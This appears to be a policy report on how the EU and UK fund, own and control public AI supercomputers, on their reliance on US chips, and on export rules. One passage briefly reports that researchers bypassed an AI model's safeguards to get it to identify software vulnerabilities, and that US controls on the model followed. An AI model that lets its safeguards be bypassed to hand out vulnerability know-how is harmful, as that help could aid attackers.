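The Spanish bid is still far short of the national money it may need. Spain and Portugal have pledged €200 million for phase 1, exactly the amount that Lot 2 requires. Spain has promised another €50 million for phase 2, as Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reports. The EU might contribute up to €800 million in that phase, and the states would have to match whatever it contributes.

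The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Construction could take up to 18 months, so the first computing time would become available around the second half of 2028. The five years of payments would then end around 2033, when the JU's mandate also ends.

### What the public controls without owning anything

The first safeguard is that the coordinator, the organisation that represents the consortium and leads the project, must be under European control. Under the call, control can come from majority ownership, veto rights, board seats, or commercial or financial ties that give someone decisive influence. The coordinator must also have real authority over the project. The European-control condition applies for the whole contract, and the JU could end the contract if a foreign company took control of the coordinator.

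Other members of the consortium face looser rules and can come from any OECD country or from various others that have agreements with the EU. Eligible countries include the United States, the UK, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. When the partners set up a new company, one of its shareholders can act as coordinator instead of the company itself. Foreign investors could then provide much of the capital, as long as the European coordinator actually runs the project.

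A separate hosting entity operates the machine. Under the regulation, this entity must have its legal seat in the EU but does not have to be under European control. Critical work such as system administration must be done in the EU by staff of the host or the coordinator.

Each gigafactory must also have a public governance body, with representatives of the Commission and of the states that fund that gigafactory. The consortium needs its approval before it

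- makes access agreements with organisations outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security,
- substantially changes the gigafactory's legal or financial structure, for instance through a change of ultimate owner, a major financial restructuring or the relocation of critical assets outside the EU, or
- significantly changes the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

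These powers resemble those of a golden share, a share that carries a veto over named decisions whatever its size, but here the public holds no shares. They are quite strong for a customer that might use a tenth of the machine, since an ordinary customer could not stop the sale of its supplier.

But the body's powers are almost entirely powers to block decisions. It can stop a takeover, while the consortium keeps its "management and operational autonomy" over matters such as prices, staff and most of its customers. The body will also monitor who uses the machine, but if it finds the consortium's checks on users too weak, it can only "suggest" further measures under the call. Each gigafactory's contract will set the body's voting rules, so the regulation doesn't make clear whether one government could veto a sale that the others supported.

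It is also unclear how long the powers last. The regulation gives seats to the states "providing public funding", so a state may no longer qualify for one once its payments stop.

### The exemption for anchor customers

Under the call's general sovereignty conditions, the gigafactory must store and process its operational data in the EU, under the jurisdiction of a member state, and protect its infrastructure from access under foreign laws. However, large commercial customers, including the big cloud companies known as hyperscalers, can rent part of the machine and keep "operational autonomy" over the services they sell from it. The call exempts these services from the general sovereignty conditions.

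Suppose the public buyers take 10% of a gigafactory's capacity and an American cloud company takes 60%. The building is in Europe, the coordinator is European, and the host's staff maintain the hardware, so the facility meets all the conditions on it. But the American company would decide what services to offer on most of the chips, and US authorities could order it to hand over customer data. The passages of the call that create the exemption don't limit how much capacity one such customer can take.

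The operator must still prevent data leaks and unauthorised access at the infrastructure level, and it must screen the end users of the whole machine, including those who come through a cloud company. The contract with the cloud company is an access agreement with a foreign organisation, so the governance body could refuse it on strategic or security grounds. This could be the body's most important power, but it would be hard to use because refusing the main customer might make the gigafactory unprofitable.

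The JU has a practical reason for the exemption. Public contracts cover at most about a third of the equipment cost, so bidders need other income. They must show they have potential customers, and hyperscalers can sign large contracts early. The JU hopes European companies will take over more of the capacity later, and bidders must present a timetable for widening their customer base.

In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, argues that the gigafactories may rely on the same American companies whose dominance they were supposed to reduce. She cites a Commission assessment that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of the demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. American investors also finance much of the growth in European data centres, so both the private capital and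 the customers could be American.

Warso acknowledges that gigafactories won't necessarily follow the rest of the market. The public purchases might attract other investors, and she counts the EU-controlled coordinator and the limits on subcontracting as real attempts to steer the gigafactories. The contracts with anchor customers will be better evidence than the tender conditions, but none exist yet.

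### Is buying time a better deal than buying chips?

Buying computing time carries less financial risk for the public. The EU pays nothing until the machine works, so if a consortium runs out of money during construction, its investors and lenders bear the loss. If the JU helped pay for the hardware upfront, it might be left with 17% of an unfinished supercomputer. Paying in instalments also gives the public buyers some leverage, since they can presumably withhold money if the service is poor.

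The public buyers also avoid responsibility for old equipment, but this advantage is limited because the contract fixes the price for about as long as the chips remain useful. If better chips make computing much cheaper after two years, the buyers will still pay the agreed price for time on the older ones. Shorter contracts would have protected them better but done less to help the consortium borrow money.

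For the same reason, not owning the hardware is no great loss in itself. Suppose the EU had paid €200 million for hardware and its share was worth 10% of that after five years. When the consortium took over that share, the EU would have received computing time worth €20 million, which is useful but small compared with the original payment.

The difference in computing time could matter more. In the earlier example, €200 million spent on computing time might buy a third as many chip-hours as the same sum put into hardware. Some of this gap is the price of software and support that many public users need anyway, but expert users who need only the hardware get less for their money.

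Public users may also find it difficult to get many chips at once. The consortium schedules their work alongside that of its commercial customers. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model, it only has to make its "best efforts" to provide a single block of computing power. A public body that owned part of the machine would negotiate as an owner, but this would not guarantee better terms, because these also depend on the contract.

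Warso raises a broader objection, drawing on the economist Daniela Gabor's work on the "de-risking state". When a government relies on private investors to build what it wants, it has to make the project profitable enough for them, which limits the conditions it can impose. The anchor-customer exemption fits this pattern quite well. But partial ownership would not have solved the problem, since the consortium would still have needed private money for about two-thirds of the equipment and customers for most of the computing time.

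The public's bargaining position is weakest when the five years end. If the JU owned part of the hardware, it could negotiate to extend its ownership or trade the hardware's remaining value for more access. If it had bought only computing time, it would need a new contract, possibly in competition with cloud companies that can pay more.

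## Who owns and runs the UK's public AI supercomputers?

Universities run the UK's public AI supercomputers. The University of Bristol used a government grant to buy its machine, Isambard-AI, in its own name, whereas the EuroHPC JU owns most of the machines it helps pay for. The government is directly buying some of the chips for the next British machine, so that machine may follow a different model.

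The AIRR gives UK researchers, smaller companies and public bodies free computing time. It opened in July 2025 with Isambard-AI and an older Cambridge machine, Dawn. Cambridge has since gained a second machine, Zenith. The main funders are UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that distributes government research money, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy until a new prime minister broke it up in July 2026.

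### Isambard-AI

The best evidence on ownership is the procurement notice, University of Bristol's *Isambard AI* (2023). The university is the buyer, and the supplier is Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker. A DSIT grant, passed on by UKRI, funded the contract, which is worth £175.9 million before VAT. The notice doesn't mention legal title, but in an ordinary sale title goes to the buyer, so the university is almost certainly the owner.

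HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023) puts the university's award at £225 million. The contract would come to £211 million with 20% VAT, which is nearly all of the award. The government is also paying £75 million towards five years of running costs, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*.

The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, as ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports. That is roughly 5,400 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of JUPITER's total.

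On a crude average, Bristol paid about £32,000 per chip, while the JU's purchase contract for JUPITER works out at roughly €11,000. Bristol's contract also covers the self-contained units that house the machine, backup power, five years of support and eventual decommissioning, which explains part of the gap. Weak competition may explain some of the rest, as suppliers on an approved panel had two weeks to respond and only HPE did.

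The University of Bristol owns the machine, and its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing built it and runs it. The university's own researchers get only 5% of the capacity, so Bristol benefits much less from owning the hardware than a private company would. Because the government doesn't own the machine, it would have to rely on the conditions of its grant if the university wanted to sell the machine or use it for something else.

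### Dawn, Zenith and rented cloud time

The University of Cambridge hosts the other two machines, Dawn and Zenith. Dawn is much smaller than Isambard-AI, with about a thousand Intel GPUs. DSIT and UKRI jointly funded Zenith. It is less clear who owns the Cambridge machines, and the source of their funding doesn't show who does, since the state also paid for Isambard-AI.

The government wants to expand the AIRR's capacity 20-fold by 2030. Isambard-AI provided most of the original capacity, so the target is probably somewhat more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is about the size of one large EU gigafactory after its expansion.

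Some of the new capacity will be rented. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a contract worth an estimated £250 million including VAT, to run until March 2029 with a possible extra year. A single supplier would manage the service and buy computing time from several cloud companies, or provide some from its own data centres. It would also connect the rented machines to the existing AIRR user portal. The state would have no direct contract with most of the companies that own the hardware.

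### Two different £750 million supercomputers

In June 2026, the Starmer government's AI Hardware Plan promised a £750 million supercomputer for the AIRR. The machine will combine several types of chip, with a core of established hardware for general AI work and specialised chips for inference.

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for organisations that might host the machine, divides the budget as follows:

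| Part of the machine | Budget |
|---|---|
| New inference chips, through an advance market commitment | £150 million |
| More specialised hardware, in a later purchase | £250 million |
| Hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure | £350 million |

More than half of the money is therefore for specialised hardware, some of which is not yet on the market. The £350 million has to cover the building as well as the established chips, although DSIT may add money for running costs and a quantum module. The first phase, with the chips from the advance market commitment, should open in early 2028, and the full machine should open in the 2029–30 financial year.

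The AIRR machine is separate from the supercomputer planned for Edinburgh and has its own funding, though there has been some confusion between the two, which each have a budget of £750 million. The UK government's press release for the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, describes the Edinburgh project as additional to the plan's £1.1 billion. The AIRR machine, the innovation, security and skills programmes and the British Business Bank's investment already add up to about £1.12 billion, so the plan's total cannot include another £750 million for Edinburgh.

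| | AIRR mixed-chip supercomputer | Next National Supercomputing Service |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | AI, especially large-scale inference | High-precision modelling and simulation, such as climate models |
| Site | Open to bids from UK research organisations | University of Edinburgh |
| Replaces | Nothing | ARCHER2, Edinburgh's current national supercomputer |
| Buyer of the hardware | The government for the first inference chips, undecided for the rest | UKRI |

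UKRI (2025) told suppliers that it would run the tender for the Edinburgh hardware itself. It will therefore probably own that machine, unlike Isambard-AI, for which it only passed on a grant.

DSIT left the final funding mechanism for the mixed-chip machine open. A lead research organisation must provide the data centre and run the service, while the government decides who may use the machine. The government could keep the hardware and pay the host to operate it, much as the EuroHPC JU does, or give the host a grant to buy the parts other than the experimental chips. With a grant, the state might own those chips and a university the rest.

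Edinburgh could in principle host both machines, since any UK research organisation with experience of running a national computing service could apply to host the AIRR one.

### How the advance market commitment works

A start-up with an unfinished chip is unlikely to win an ordinary tender, because the buyer wants to see a working product. Under an advance market commitment, the buyer instead makes a binding promise to buy the chip if it meets the specification.

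Narayan (2025), in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter from the AI minister to a House of Lords committee, announced up to £100 million for this, which the June plan raised to £150 million. The process has four steps:

1. The government sets technical specifications for inference hardware that outperforms the best on the market.
2. Companies bid, and the government signs contracts with the ones it selects.
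3. The companies finish developing the hardware.
4. The government buys the hardware once it reaches the performance benchmark, and installs it in the AIRR.

Ministers presented the scheme mainly as help for British start-ups. The June documents also invited "innovative startups" and AI hardware companies in general, so foreign firms may have been allowed to compete.

The government buys the chips only if they meet the benchmark, so most of the technical risk stays with the company. Suppose a firm spends £80 million developing a chip and has a contract to sell the government £50 million worth. If the chip falls short, the government pays nothing and the firm's investors lose the £80 million. If it succeeds, the firm still needs other customers to make a profit, but it can show them a working system in a national supercomputer.

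The exact split of the risk depends on each contract. If a firm receives part of the price at earlier milestones, such as completing a prototype, the public could lose that money. The state also owns shares in some of these firms, and those shares could lose value even if the state never has to pay for a chip.

Even a chip that passes the test might be a poor purchase. Researchers may have to adapt their software to an unfamiliar design, and a young company may not survive long enough to maintain the chip. A chip that beats everything on the market in 2026 may also be unremarkable by 2028, but the government presumably has to buy it if it meets the agreed benchmark.

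If a new chip fails, the AIRR would also be short of computing capacity. The government can spend the money on something else, but users would have to wait for a replacement. The planned mix of suppliers limits the damage, since the established hardware should still work.

The EU's gigafactory contracts protect the public in a similar way, because payments start only after a technical audit. But the British firms' investors take a much bigger risk, since those firms have to make their chips work first, whereas a gigafactory consortium can buy chips that already work.

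### The contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai

The government had planned to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026 but announced the winners in December, in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million in total.

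Fractile develops chips, software and complete systems for inference. Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, will supply servers called Iris. Its technology performs some of the calculations with light instead of electrons, which could save a lot of energy. The government also owns shares in Fractile and OLIX through the Sovereign AI Fund.

By choosing three firms, the government reduces the chance that it ends up with no new chips, but it gets a smaller system from each. Every extra type of hardware also needs its own software and expertise. The software layer that is supposed to coordinate all the chips in the mixed-chip machine still has to be built.

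The schedule looks tight because the first phase is due to open in early 2028, little more than a year after the announcement, and the government says new chips can take years to develop. But the firms had started developing theirs long before they won these contracts.

The contracts are fairly small compared with private investment in the sector. In May 2026 Fractile alone raised £165 million, more than all three contracts combined. The firms may therefore benefit more from the chance to prove their hardware on real research than from the revenue.

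### AI Growth Zones

Most of the new AI computing capacity in the UK will be privately owned. AI Growth Zones are areas where the government helps companies build large data centres, for instance by speeding up planning decisions and grid connections. The companies pay for and own the buildings and chips. The UK government had counted £28 billion of confirmed private investment by June 2026, about 37 times the budget of the mixed-chip supercomputer.

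The South Wales zone has eight sites between Newport and Bridgend, including a former Ford engine plant. Narayan named Microsoft and the data centre company Vantage as partners and expected about £10 billion of private investment and more than 5,000 jobs over ten years. The government is contributing £5 million directly, which will pay for local skills and AI adoption, not chips or computing time.

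Announced investment is not always firm. *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal*, from the technology trade association techUK, notes that the zone did not yet have a fully secured investor when the government announced it.

The government would like Growth Zones to use British chips alongside those of established suppliers. It can order British chips for the AIRR, but in a Growth Zone it has to persuade the data centre's owner, who will want chips that customers already know how to use. This is one reason to put new chips into a public machine first, where their designers can collect evidence to show private buyers.

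### The UK's limited role in EuroHPC

The UK joined the EuroHPC JU in 2024, but only for research and innovation projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The UK does not help buy the JU's supercomputers, and a British university could not host one because the hosting entity must be in an EU member state. British companies can join a gigafactory consortium, but they cannot coordinate it.

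The UK therefore has to pay for its machines without EU money, but it doesn't have to share computing time with the EU or accept the JU as the owner. It can choose a different arrangement for each machine, which helps explain why ownership is less uniform in the UK than in the EuroHPC system.

### A new government and an autumn Budget

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and split up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology within days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, move to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation go to the enlarged business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) reports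 that experts were divided over the changes.

The AIRR could fall under either department, since it is both research infrastructure and part of the AI strategy. A week after the reorganisation, the call for hosts still gave the final choice of site to the science and technology secretary, whose department, DSIT, Burnham was already dismantling. DSIT was also supposed to control access to the new machine. Both departments put their names to the December chip contracts, so the contracts don't settle which of them will take over that role.

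The government's website now labels the AI Hardware Plan as a publication of the previous government. The label alone does not cancel anything in the plan, and the December contracts show that the advance market commitment continued after the change of government.

The new chancellor, John Healey, presented a Budget on 28 October with more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for biosecurity and another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. None of these three items pays for a new AIRR machine.

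The same Budget cut departments' capital budgets, which pay for long-lived assets such as supercomputers. Coe (2026) explains in *The Budget* that a new 1% cut adds to an earlier one, bringing the total to 2% a year from 2027–28 to 2029–30. The government plans to build the mixed-chip supercomputer in those same years.

If the cut were spread evenly across all projects, the machine's funding would fall by at most £15 million, which would probably be manageable. But departments can choose where to cut. The £146.8 million for new chips is under contract. The later £250 million purchase is only planned, so it would be much easier to delay or shrink.

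## How much do these programmes depend on foreign chips?

American companies designed every accelerator in the main public AI machines in the EU and the UK, and Nvidia designed most of them. The table covers six machines that were in use by the end of 2025.

| Machine | Country | Accelerator | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 |
| Leonardo | Italy | Nvidia A100 | 13,800 |
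| LUMI | Finland | AMD MI250X | 11,900 |
| Isambard-AI | UK | Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | Nvidia H100 | 4,500 |
| Dawn | UK | Intel Max 1550 | 1,000 |

Nvidia designed about 79% of these 60,600 accelerators, AMD about 20%, and Intel the rest. Nvidia's share is similar in the EU (78%) and the UK (84%). Weighting the chips by 8-bit speed raises Nvidia's overall share to roughly 92%, because each of LUMI's older AMD chips is about a fifth as fast as an Nvidia H100.

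AMD is supplying more of the newer machines. Its chips are in Zenith at Cambridge and will be in Alice Recoque in France, although Daedalus in Greece uses Nvidia's. Having a second supplier helps public buyers negotiate prices and protects them if one company has production problems, but they are still exposed to US export law, which applies to both companies.

### The supply chain of one accelerator

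Each GH200 in JUPITER combines a GPU with a central processor, which sends data to the GPU and runs the parts of a program that don't run on the GPU. Companies in at least six countries contribute to the GH200.

| Step | Main suppliers | European or British suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, US | Arm, UK, designed the central processor's cores |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence, US | Siemens, Germany, owns a large competitor |
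| Chipmaking machines | US, Japanese and Dutch companies | ASML, Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | None this advanced, though the US company Intel has a comparable plant in Ireland |
| Memory | Mainly SK Hynix, South Korea | None |
| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | None on this scale |
| Building the supercomputer | Eviden, France, and ParTec, Germany | Both |
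| Basic software | Nvidia's CUDA | None that is comparable |

TSMC uses ASML's machines to print the GPU's circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. It then mounts the GPU beside stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. Eviden puts the finished modules into racks. Researchers' programs run on the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its own chips, so moving a program to another company's chips can take a lot of work.

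Europe is strong at the beginning and end of this chain but does little in the middle. The Dutch government has some bargaining power because it could restrict exports of ASML's machines. But chip factories already have the machines they use today, so a ban would mostly hurt factories that have yet to open, and it would not give Europe any chips.

Arm is Britain's main strength in chips. According to the UK government's hardware plan, Arm's technology is in many of the most advanced AI chips, and the company now produces its own central processor for AI agents. However, Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm. The government also acknowledges in the plan that leading-edge fabrication is concentrated in a few places worldwide and is hard for small companies to access.

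### Delivered chips and the next order

A chip that a public body has bought and installed keeps working even if relations with the supplier break down. JUPITER's GPUs, for example, can run calculations without Nvidia's approval. But Nvidia could refuse to supply spare parts, software updates or technical help, either by choice or because the US government ordered it to.

The effects would build up slowly. The host could replace the first broken modules from its stock of spares and later take parts from other racks. Without security fixes, it would have to accept a growing risk of attack or disconnect the machine from the internet. New versions of AI software would eventually stop supporting the old drivers, the programs that let an operating system control the chips. The machine might run for years, but it would have fewer working chips and become harder to use.

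A maintenance contract offers only limited protection. Isambard-AI's contract with HPE includes five years of support, but HPE is American and would have to obey a US order banning that support. Eviden is European and could keep repairing JUPITER's racks and cooling, but it can't make replacement Nvidia GPUs.

Blocking new chip orders would do more damage, and sooner. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a country that could not buy new chips for two years would fall behind by a factor of about six. The programmes with the most chips still to buy are the most exposed, above all the gigafactories and the UK's planned 20-fold expansion of the AIRR.

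A supplier's government can also attach conditions to the next order, and some of these apply to chips that the customer already has.

### US export rules for Europe

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its rules cover a GPU that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Germany, because TSMC uses American technology to make it.

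The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The UK and the EU countries that host the machines above are not on these lists, so an ordinary shipment to them needs no licence.

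Two exceptions matter in Europe. Exporters need a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates, as BIS (2026) stated in guidance on 31 May. The November rule also covers data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to such companies.

The threshold for "significant" is fairly low. BIS measures a chip's total processing performance as its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of roughly 15,800. The limit is 12 million for one data centre or a group of linked ones:

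12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A large gigafactory with the minimum 40,000 H100-equivalents would therefore reach the limit if it rented about 2% of its capacity to Chinese-owned customers.

The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served them above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In effect, BIS is using its control over future exports to influence how data centres use chips they already have.

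BIS was more cautious about delivered chips in its May guidance. The guidance did not require data centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules to stop using or servicing their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

European buyers may also pay a US tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% charge, announced in January 2026, on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. Buyers can presumably avoid it if the supplier ships directly from Asia.

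### How quickly the rules have changed

Europe's easy access to chips depends on American policy, which has changed several times since the start of 2025. That January, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the top tier could have bought unlimited chips, those in the middle tier would have faced limits, and the bottom tier was for countries the US considered a threat.

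The rule put ten EU member states, including Germany and France, in the top tier with the UK, and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in the middle tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

In between, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. It withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld wrote that the department had considered requiring security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centres for exports of 200,000 chips or more. For exports of up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give the US government assurances.

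A large gigafactory would probably have fallen into the lower band. If each chip were as fast as four H100s, the consortium would need only 25,000 of them to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even that purchase would have required an agreement between governments. An official called the draft preliminary, so it is evidence of what American officials were considering, not of a settled policy towards Europe.

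### Location checks on exported chips

No US law yet requires chips sent to Europe to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would change this. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported to any foreign country. The mechanism would allow someone to check whether the chips had been illegally diverted.

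The department could choose among several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and pings, which are signals a GPU sends so that others can work out its location. An industry group that includes Nvidia has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

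Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that were under consideration for the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence act. If the Chip Security Act becomes law that month, the checks could begin by the end of 2027, before the first gigafactories and the UK's mixed-chip supercomputer are due to open.

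The bill would not allow the US to switch off European supercomputers. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a permitted area. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier version provided for a study of additional features, including ways to slow a chip down, and would have let the government then make those features compulsory.

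If a GPU regularly pinged its location to an American company or agency, though, it might break the EU's own rules. The gigafactory call requires operational data to stay in the EU, including telemetry, the data that machines automatically send about their own condition. Inspections would avoid this problem, but they could mean letting people who act for the US government into the building.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models

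On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The government imposed the controls because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company added a new safeguard anyway, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Selected American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after US approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners.

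BIS used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had already sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about hardware exports to China. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that using export controls on access to an AI model was new.

What should most worry European buyers of chips is that the US government cut off users in allied countries within hours. It exempted none of those countries. It could send a similar letter about chips, and the legal basis would be firmer because shipping a chip to Bristol is plainly an export. By contrast, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

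But the episode is not evidence that the US can turn off chips it has already sold. Anthropic could withdraw the models because users reached them through servers it controlled, whereas a researcher running a downloaded model on JUPITER would have noticed no change. The episode also does not show that the US is willing to cut off Europe's chip supply, since the dispute concerned one company's safeguards and ended in less than three weeks.

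A supplier can cut off rented computing time, as it can access to a model, but not a chip it has already sold. If the AIRR rents capacity from an American cloud company, that company could suspend access as quickly as Anthropic did. Rozenshtein doubts that current export law covers remote use, but the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend it to remote access.

### European processors in EuroHPC machines

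The 2026 regulation from the Council of the European Union requires the JU to base its work "as far as possible on a European supply chain", while also using the best components. These aims conflict for accelerators, because the best ones are American. The JU must also protect the security of its supply chain when it buys supercomputers, but this does not oblige it to buy European chips.

SiPearl, a French company, is the furthest along. TSMC makes SiPearl's Rhea1, a central processor with 80 Arm cores, in Taiwan. SiPearl finished the design in 2025, years later than planned, and JUPITER opened that September without the module that will contain the chips.

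The module's planned speed is about 0.005 exaFLOPs in 64-bit calculations, around half a percent of the speed of JUPITER's Nvidia part. More importantly, Rhea1 is a central processor, so it could replace one from Intel or AMD, but JUPITER would still need its GPU accelerators. Its successor, Rhea2, is also a central processor and is due to go into Alice Recoque alongside AMD's accelerators.

A EuroHPC project called DARE is more directly relevant to AI. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads the project, which began in March 2025 with a budget of about €240 million. Its partners are developing a central processor, an accelerator for scientific computing and an AI inference chip. All three use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, so the designers don't need a licence from Arm.

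The Dutch company Axelera AI is designing the inference chip. There are no measurements of it yet, but Axelera's earlier Metis chip gives some idea of the starting point. Metis has a peak speed of 214 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a ninth of an H100's, though the comparison is slightly unfair because Metis is a low-power chip for devices such as cameras and robots.

DARE's first phase lasts three years, so its chips will probably come too late for the first gigafactories. The chips are also likely to be made in Asia, since no European company can make chips as advanced as TSMC's.

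### British inference chips

The UK is concentrating on chips for inference, a narrower target than a chip that can do everything. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai must deliver working hardware for the first phase of the mixed-chip supercomputer in early 2028.

None of the three has published independent measurements on a large public machine. The hardware plan says Lumai's technology is faster and more energy-efficient than conventional silicon but gives no figures, and its profile of Fractile has no performance results either. The advance market commitment should eventually produce some evidence, because the government pays only for hardware that meets its benchmark.

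Tests may come sooner from the Scaling Inference Lab, which the government research funder ARIA set up with £50 million. The plan adds at least £20 million so that more companies can build larger systems and try them on real AI workloads.

Britain has no factory for leading-edge processors, so any of these companies that needs one must use one abroad. The plan offers them a network of "trusted" manufacturers and partnerships with other countries. Lumai computes with light, which may reduce its need for the most advanced silicon. Britain makes some optical and other specialised components, but a complete server also needs memory and ordinary processors, most of which come from abroad.

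### Optional European hardware in the gigafactories

The EuroHPC JU's call for tenders is much firmer about software than about chips. Each consortium is expected to be running a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software within four years of its gigafactory's opening, which would be around 2032 if the first gigafactories open in 2028. The software should be open source where this meets performance and market requirements.

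For hardware, the call only "encourages" bidders to consider European solutions by phase 2. Bidders may propose European-designed chips if they judge them mature and competitive enough, so a consortium that buys only American chips breaks no rule.

But the JU also wants the "latest, cutting-edge" processors and has designed the call's award criteria to favour bids that use them. A bidder that set aside space for a slower European chip would risk losing points and paying more for electricity. Consortia also have to compete for commercial customers, most of whom already have software for Nvidia's chips.

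The software clause may help European chips more than the hardware clause. If users' programs run on open software that works with several types of chip, an operator can add a European accelerator later without asking everyone to rewrite their code. But a European cloud platform could itself depend on CUDA, which would make the change as hard as before.

### Domestic design or secure supply from allies

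The best argument for designing chips domestically is that it gives a country bargaining power. The hardware plan aims to make the UK an "indispensable partner" in a few areas and explicitly rejects copying the whole global supply chain. A country that supplies something others need is harder to cut off, as ASML's position suggests. A domestic designer could also keep supplying software updates and engineers if the US ordered its own companies to stop.

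However, chips designed in Britain or Europe still depend on other countries. A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's production in Taiwan would cut off the supply of Rhea1 as well as Nvidia's GPUs. US export rules can also cover foreign-designed chips that are fast enough and made with American technology, so a successful European accelerator might need American permission for some sales.

Cost is the main argument for buying chips from allies. Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, while the UK has set aside £400 million to buy specialised chips over several years. British firms can't outspend Nvidia, so they can compete in inference only if a different design gives them a large advantage.

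But supply from allies is secure only while those allies remain committed to it, and the rapid changes in US policy are a reason to doubt that the US will. Buying from both Nvidia and AMD doesn't reduce this risk, because both are US companies. An agreement with the US government might, although a later administration could abandon it.

The UK plan combines the two approaches. The £146.8 million for new British chips is about a fifth of the mixed-chip supercomputer's budget, which seems a reasonable price for a chance at a useful domestic supplier. The new chips would be a poor substitute for the established ones in the rest of the machine. In the meantime, hosts can reduce the risk from a sudden cut-off by keeping more spares and paying programmers to make important software run on more than one company's chips.

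## What does the UK government own in AI chip firms, and on what terms?

The UK government owns shares in two designers of AI chips, OLIX and Fractile, and in Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of chip work together. It has not disclosed the size of any stake. Its published terms do not require the companies to stay in Britain or to turn down foreign buyers.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

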